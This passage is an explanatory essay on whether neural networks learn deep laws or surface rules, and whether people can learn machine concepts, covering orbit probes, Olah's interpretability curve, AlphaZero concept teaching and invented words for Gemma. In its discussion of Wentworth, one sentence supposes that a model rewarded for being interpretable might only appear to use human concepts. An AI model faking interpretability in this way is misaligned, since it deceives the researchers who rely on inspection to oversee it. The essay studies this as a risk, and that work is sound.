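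Liu and colleagues also made the problem easier. Each simulated system had one planet, and all the stars had the same mass, so the network never had to learn how gravity varies with a star's mass. They speculate that a network that had learned Newton's law could handle cases very different from its training data, but the probes don't show that it could. A network can represent the force in one set of orbits without having a law that works for a heavier star. Liu and colleagues also tested their network with probes, while Vafa and colleagues used new tasks, so we don't know whether Liu's network would learn to predict forces from a few examples.

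### The same output from different parts

A network can also get every answer right while doing the same job in several unrelated ways. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes the position of a point and calculates its colour. Because the input has only two dimensions, we can draw each neuron's output as its own picture and see how the network builds the final image.

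One of these networks draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they found interesting, and the networks behind the images grew gradually from simpler ones. Kumar and colleagues used ordinary training to produce another network that drew the same skull but had a very different internal structure. The Picbreeder network was largely orderly, with separate parts for separate features of the image. In the other network, the information about a single feature was scattered across disconnected parts, which also affected unrelated features. The researchers call this scattered, overlapping structure a *fractured entangled representation*.

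If a network does arithmetic one way in calculus problems and another way in physics problems, learning a better way to do the arithmetic in calculus problems won't improve its arithmetic in physics problems. Similarly, an astronomer who stated the ellipse rule separately for each of six planets would have to make any correction six times.

Changing a single parameter in the Picbreeder network tended to alter one meaningful feature of the picture, while changing one in the other network more often spoiled the picture. So the difference affects what a network can do next, even when both networks currently produce the same output.

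The skull example comes from a toy problem, and the Picbreeder networks had some advantages. They could use functions such as a symmetrical bell curve, which makes it easy to draw both sides of a face with one calculation. They also developed without a fixed target, while ordinary training aimed at one finished image. Kumar and colleagues offer the idea as a hypothesis about large models and don't claim that all networks trained in the usual way must have this problem. But the skull does show that we can't infer a shared rule from correct outputs alone, which is a reason to be careful when interpreting any large network's success on familiar tasks.

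### Which results are about size?

Many of these experiments changed something other than the size of the network.

| Work | Did network size vary? | What else varied |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Yes, up to 1.5 billion parameters | Amount of data |
| Finzi and colleagues | Yes, from 70 million to several billion parameters | Amount of data, in proportion to size |
| Nanda and colleagues | Not in the main comparison | Length of training |
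| Kataria | Yes | Amount of data, weight decay and the size of each training adjustment |
| Song and Ye | Yes | Size of the table and several training settings |
| Vafa and colleagues | No | The tasks used for testing, and the design of the network in Othello |
| Liu and colleagues | Only in the tests of the map | Bins, added errors, amount of data and number of visible positions |
| Kumar and colleagues | Not in the main comparison | The method of finding the network |

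The experiments that varied network size measured when networks store examples, how soon they generalise and how much information they contain, but didn't compare a shallow law with a deeper one. The orbit experiments did, but there the number of visible positions made the difference. In the rule 54 experiments, a larger compute budget led some networks to a much shorter model only when the researchers had trained them on the steps in between.

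There is little direct evidence that size alone helps networks find deeper laws or prevents them from doing so. In studies where the rule was known, very small networks failed to find it, and large ones often found it after memorising the examples. Whether the large networks found it depended heavily on the amount of data and how they were trained.

The orbit experiments also suggest why making a network larger might not be enough to find deeper laws. Training rewards good predictions, and an ellipse already predicts the orbit of a single planet around a star well. Training a larger network on the same orbits would therefore do little to replace Kepler's account with Newton's. It would do more if the data included planets heavy enough to pull one another off their ellipses, as Neptune does to Uranus.

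## Which kind of concept is harder for people to understand?

Liu and colleagues could recognise Kepler's ellipse and Newton's force inside a network because they already knew both. If a network used categories or a law that people had never thought of, we would have to learn the concept from the network. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (2019) presents a curve that suggests how hard this might become. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most kinds of thinking about as well as a person.) Olah studies the insides of neural networks, and at the time he led a team at OpenAI that did this.

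### From simple to alien

The curve plots how easily people can interpret a model against how strong the model is. It starts high, because the simplest models contain only a few numbers with obvious meanings. For example, a model might estimate a house's price by adding a fixed amount for each square metre and another for each bedroom. Somewhat stronger models are harder to interpret. Olah's theory is that they can't express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused approximations. In still stronger models, the concepts become crisper and the curve rises. Olah had noticed that InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, was easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet from 2012. He expected this trend to continue until models were about as capable as people. Beyond that point the curve falls, because the concepts are "still crisp but now quite alien".

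Hubinger presents all this as his own interpretation of Olah's views, and Olah has since played it down. In a comment on *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, a post about the dip in the curve, Olah writes that he made the graph for a talk in about 2017 and meant it as a vague intuition. He had informally observed that a network that reads handwritten digits is easy to understand with no layers between the pixels and the answer, and very hard to understand with one. He had also observed that larger image networks then become gradually easier to understand, up to InceptionV1. The fall at the far end of the curve was a guess about models that didn't exist yet.

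Olah lists several other possible causes of the dip and suspects a mixture. The weaker networks may have overfitted, learning quirks of their training examples. They may have used superposition more, with many features sharing the same neurons. Overfitting could make superposition worse, because a feature that responds to only a few training cases is rarely active and can share neurons without much interference. A shortage of capacity might also produce odd rules of thumb that end up in superposition. Or the pattern may occur only in image networks, or only in the ones he studied.

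Olah thinks superposition is the main reason language models are hard to interpret. Superposition can make a concept hard to find even if we would understand it at once, as with the feature for Arabic script. So a network can be hard to interpret without having concepts that are hard to understand.

Neel Nanda, whose team worked out how a network adds numbers on a circle, doubts that the curve applies to language models. He points out that single-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, while tiny image networks are very hard to interpret. The post's author replies that large language models may still be in the dip. That's possible, but unless we can predict where the dip ends, we could give the same reply about any large model that proved hard to interpret.

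Other readers suggest ways to reconcile the two patterns. One thinks text and whole numbers suit tidy methods because they come in separate units, whereas an image network needs many parameters just to turn pixels into meaningful features. Another proposes plotting the amount of a model's ability that we can explain, rather than the share. We might understand nearly everything a tiny transformer does and only a small part of what a large one does, but that small part could still include more abilities.

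The word "alien" could refer to either sense of abstraction. An alien category might be unfamiliar only in where its boundaries fall, as in the colour vocabularies that Zaslavsky and colleagues shifted around the colour wheel. An alien law might use quantities that nobody has defined. Someone trying to learn from a machine would face different problems in each case.

### Too many categories or an unfamiliar law

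Suppose a machine sorts patients into a thousand groups according to their risk of an illness. A doctor might understand any one group easily but couldn't keep all of them in mind. She could use a coarser version instead. If the risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each of k groups covers an equal range, the groups account for a share of the variation equal to

1 − 1/k²

Ten groups account for 99% of the variation, and a thousand account for 99.9999%. If the doctor uses ten, she loses about 1% of the variation, and she can calculate this loss before deciding whether it matters.

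Merging categories doesn't always work so well. Suppose the illness strikes only patients with an odd number of ten independent risk factors, each present in half of patients. As in the parity problem, a doctor who ignores even one factor can only guess. But if she knows the rule, she doesn't need to remember all 1,024 combinations of factors.

Olah hopes to turn a whole network into code that people can read. According to Hubinger, Olah accepts that the code might be as large as the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines. Reading 30 million lines at one per second, eight hours a day, would take almost three years. Programmers manage a project of that size by dividing it up, so that each knows one part well and the rest in outline.

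Hubinger thinks the fall at the end of the curve may happen only because an unaided person is doing the interpreting. An "amplified overseer", such as a person working with AI assistants, might still understand the concepts. Assistants would certainly help when there are many categories, since they could search and summarise them.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, doubt that even a complete map of a network's features would be enough to understand it. They point out that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, and argue that this map alone doesn't give us a meaningful understanding of how the system works. The worm has only about 300 neurons, so the size of the map can't be the only difficulty.

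A law can be short and still be hard to understand. The basic equation of quantum mechanics fits on one line:

iħ ∂ψ/∂t = Ĥψ

Here ψ describes the state of a system, Ĥ represents its energy, i is the square root of −1 and ħ is a constant. The equation specifies how the state changes with time t. A physicist in 1800 could have copied it out in a few seconds. To understand it, he would have needed a textbook, much longer than the equation, that covered some new mathematics, the idea that ψ gives only the probabilities of what we will observe, and the experiments that led anyone to believe this. The doctor can merge most of her thousand groups and still have something useful, but the physicist couldn't learn part of quantum mechanics by deleting some of the symbols.

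Other laws use familiar terms but require a long derivation, like working out perfect play from the rules of chess. Bennett's logical depth measures this kind of difficulty.

People can use an approximation to get a law's predictions without understanding the ideas behind it. For example, an astronomer who couldn't follow Einstein's theory of gravity could keep using Newton's and add a small correction to Mercury's orbit. The predictions for Mercury would then be nearly right, but the astronomer wouldn't understand why the correction was needed.

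Nanda's team could explain how their network added numbers because it used school trigonometry. If it had used mathematics nobody had invented yet, they might have recorded every multiplication without seeing why the method worked.

A single new law is therefore likely to be harder to learn than a single new category. A machine with enough new categories could still overwhelm us, but we could use some of them and ignore the rest.

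### Concepts that don't fit in a human brain

In an online discussion of the natural abstraction hypothesis, Wentworth accepts that AI systems will use some concepts that are new to us, but expects these to be of a kind that people can use. He compares them to snow. People from a culture that has never seen snow probably have no concept of it, but they would immediately recognise it as a distinct thing if they went somewhere snowy. He makes an exception for an AI with huge hardware, which could use brute force to handle abstractions too large for a human brain.

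People can learn the category "snow" from experience, but a law that explains snow may take much longer to discover. In 1611 Kepler wrote a pamphlet about why snowflakes have six corners, and he couldn't settle the question. The explanation depends on how water molecules fit together in ice, which nobody knew until the twentieth century.

Wentworth's exception covers only concepts with more parts than a person could hold in mind, which leaves out any that would fit easily but that we don't know how to learn. Another participant in the discussion raises the possibility of such concepts, comparing the move beyond human concepts to the change from classical physics to quantum mechanics. The participant writes that quantum mechanics might be very hard to teach to someone from 200 years ago, because it depends on ways of thinking that we don't know how to convey. But teaching it seems at least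 possible.

The essay under discussion is less hopeful about some demanding tasks, for which the concepts that work best might be the hardest for people to understand. If developers then rewarded a model for being easy to interpret, it might learn to appear to use human concepts when it didn't. None of the participants estimates how large the hardware would have to be for Wentworth's exception to apply.

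Chess offers some support for Wentworth. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that they could read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network, which had learned only by playing against itself. So a machine can arrive at some of our concepts without seeing a human game. We can't tell from this whether people can learn the machine's concepts that we don't already share.

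### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to chess champions

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero used and people didn't, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters who had all won world championship titles.

Before choosing a move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations of the game. The researchers looked for directions in its network's activations that separated the continuation it chose from those it rejected. Each direction had to depend on as few neurons as possible. They used positions where two versions of AlphaZero from late in its training disagreed about the best move, because these were more likely to yield advanced concepts.

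They then filtered these candidates in two ways. One was to test whether a concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the earlier version on some of those positions and tested it on others. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

The researchers also tested for novelty by checking whether they could reconstruct a concept's direction more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in games between human grandmasters. This eliminated 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both tests.

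Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally tried four new puzzles per concept. The researchers didn't name or explain the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles solved before learning | Puzzles solved after learning |
|---|---|---|
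| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, because it included so few players. They also acknowledge that puzzles vary in difficulty, and that the players may have learned to look for surprising moves in general instead of the particular concepts. The researchers dealt with a similar problem for the student program by also training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, from which it learned much less, but they had no such comparison for the grandmasters.

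One of the concepts shows what the players were trying to learn. In an early position, a grandmaster chose to develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which tempted Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the defences around Black's king. Four moves later, White could give up a queen for a knight and a bishop, nine points for six by the usual count, and still have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if Black had not moved the pawn.

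Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but they wouldn't normally have combined them this way for a long-term advantage. The grandmaster who worked on this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two afterwards.

The results suggest that experts can learn some unfamiliar categories from a few examples. Each concept groups positions that call for a similar plan, and the groups don't match the ones that players already use. But the study provides little evidence about the difficulty of having too many categories, because no player had to learn more than four. The researchers also chose concepts that another program could learn, so the results may not apply to concepts it couldn't.

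To describe the activations in one late layer of AlphaZero's network, the researchers needed 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for games between grandmasters, a difference of about 5%. This indirect evidence gives no sign that AlphaZero used a vast number of extra categories. However, both counts come from AlphaZero's network, so they don't measure how many distinctions the human players were making.

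The study also did not test whether people could learn a new law. Nobody taught the players a short rule from which they could derive the right moves, and the researchers warn that their descriptions may not fully capture the concepts. The players could follow AlphaZero's long calculations once they had seen them, but one still called an idea "hard to spot". Schut and colleagues set aside the part of AlphaZero's strength that comes from computing power alone. A player can learn the result of a long calculation from a lesson and still be unable to do the next one.

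### New words for a model's concepts

Schut and colleagues taught with examples partly to avoid describing the concepts in words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose inventing new words instead. They expect the differences between human and machine concepts to grow as machines become more capable, and think we will misunderstand a machine concept if we give it the name of the nearest human one.

They argue that a useful word must be neither too precise nor too general. We have no word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one person's table because we would hardly ever use it. "Thing" applies so widely that it conveys very little information. The same trade-off between simplicity and accuracy applies to colour words. This part of the proposal is about coarse-graining.

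New words could also help with laws, because a law needs names for its terms. Without the word "energy", physicists would have to repeat a long definition every time they stated that energy is conserved. But Hewitt and his co-authors acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept doesn't mean we understand it. The shorter statement doesn't help someone who has never learned the definition.

One method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent it. In one experiment, researchers used this method to teach a human idea, variety, to Gemma, a language model from Google. They trained a new word to make Gemma's answers more varied and asked it to guess a number from 1 to 9. Without the word, Gemma guessed 5 and 7 so often that even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target. With the word in the request, its guesses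 were much more varied.

Only one of their experiments went in the other direction. They trained a word to mean an answer that Gemma rates as good. When they used the word to ask for extremely good answers, Gemma gave the answers an average score of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. Reading the answers also suggested that Gemma rates effusive language highly and refusals poorly. The researchers present their experiments only as a proof of concept, and they didn't test whether other people could learn the word's meaning.

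In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) later tested whether a model could explain such words. They trained new words for seven behaviours, such as flattery or short answers, and asked a newer version of Gemma what each word meant. They then replaced each word with the model's explanation and checked whether the behaviour stayed the same. In the following table, 0% is the model's normal behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the word's training examples.

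| Behaviour | New word | Model's longer description | First synonym it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Average for all seven | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The longer descriptions usually worked well, so the model could often put what it had learned into ordinary language. It was much worse at describing the habit of saying "like", even though the new word reliably produced that habit and people would find it easy to describe.

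A description can also work on a model even if people can't understand it. Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for a word that produced one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. "Lack" also reduced the median length of another Google model's answers from 37 sentences to four. Few people would guess that "lack" means "brief" here, so Hewitt and colleagues call it a "machine-only synonym".

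These tests used categories of answer, most of which people had chosen in advance. They don't show whether a new word can help us understand a category that only a machine uses, let alone a new law. The researchers measured success with computer programs and language models, so finding out what people learn would take a different experiment. For example, researchers could train a word on a machine's own concept, show people answers that do and don't fit it, and see whether they can sort new answers correctly.
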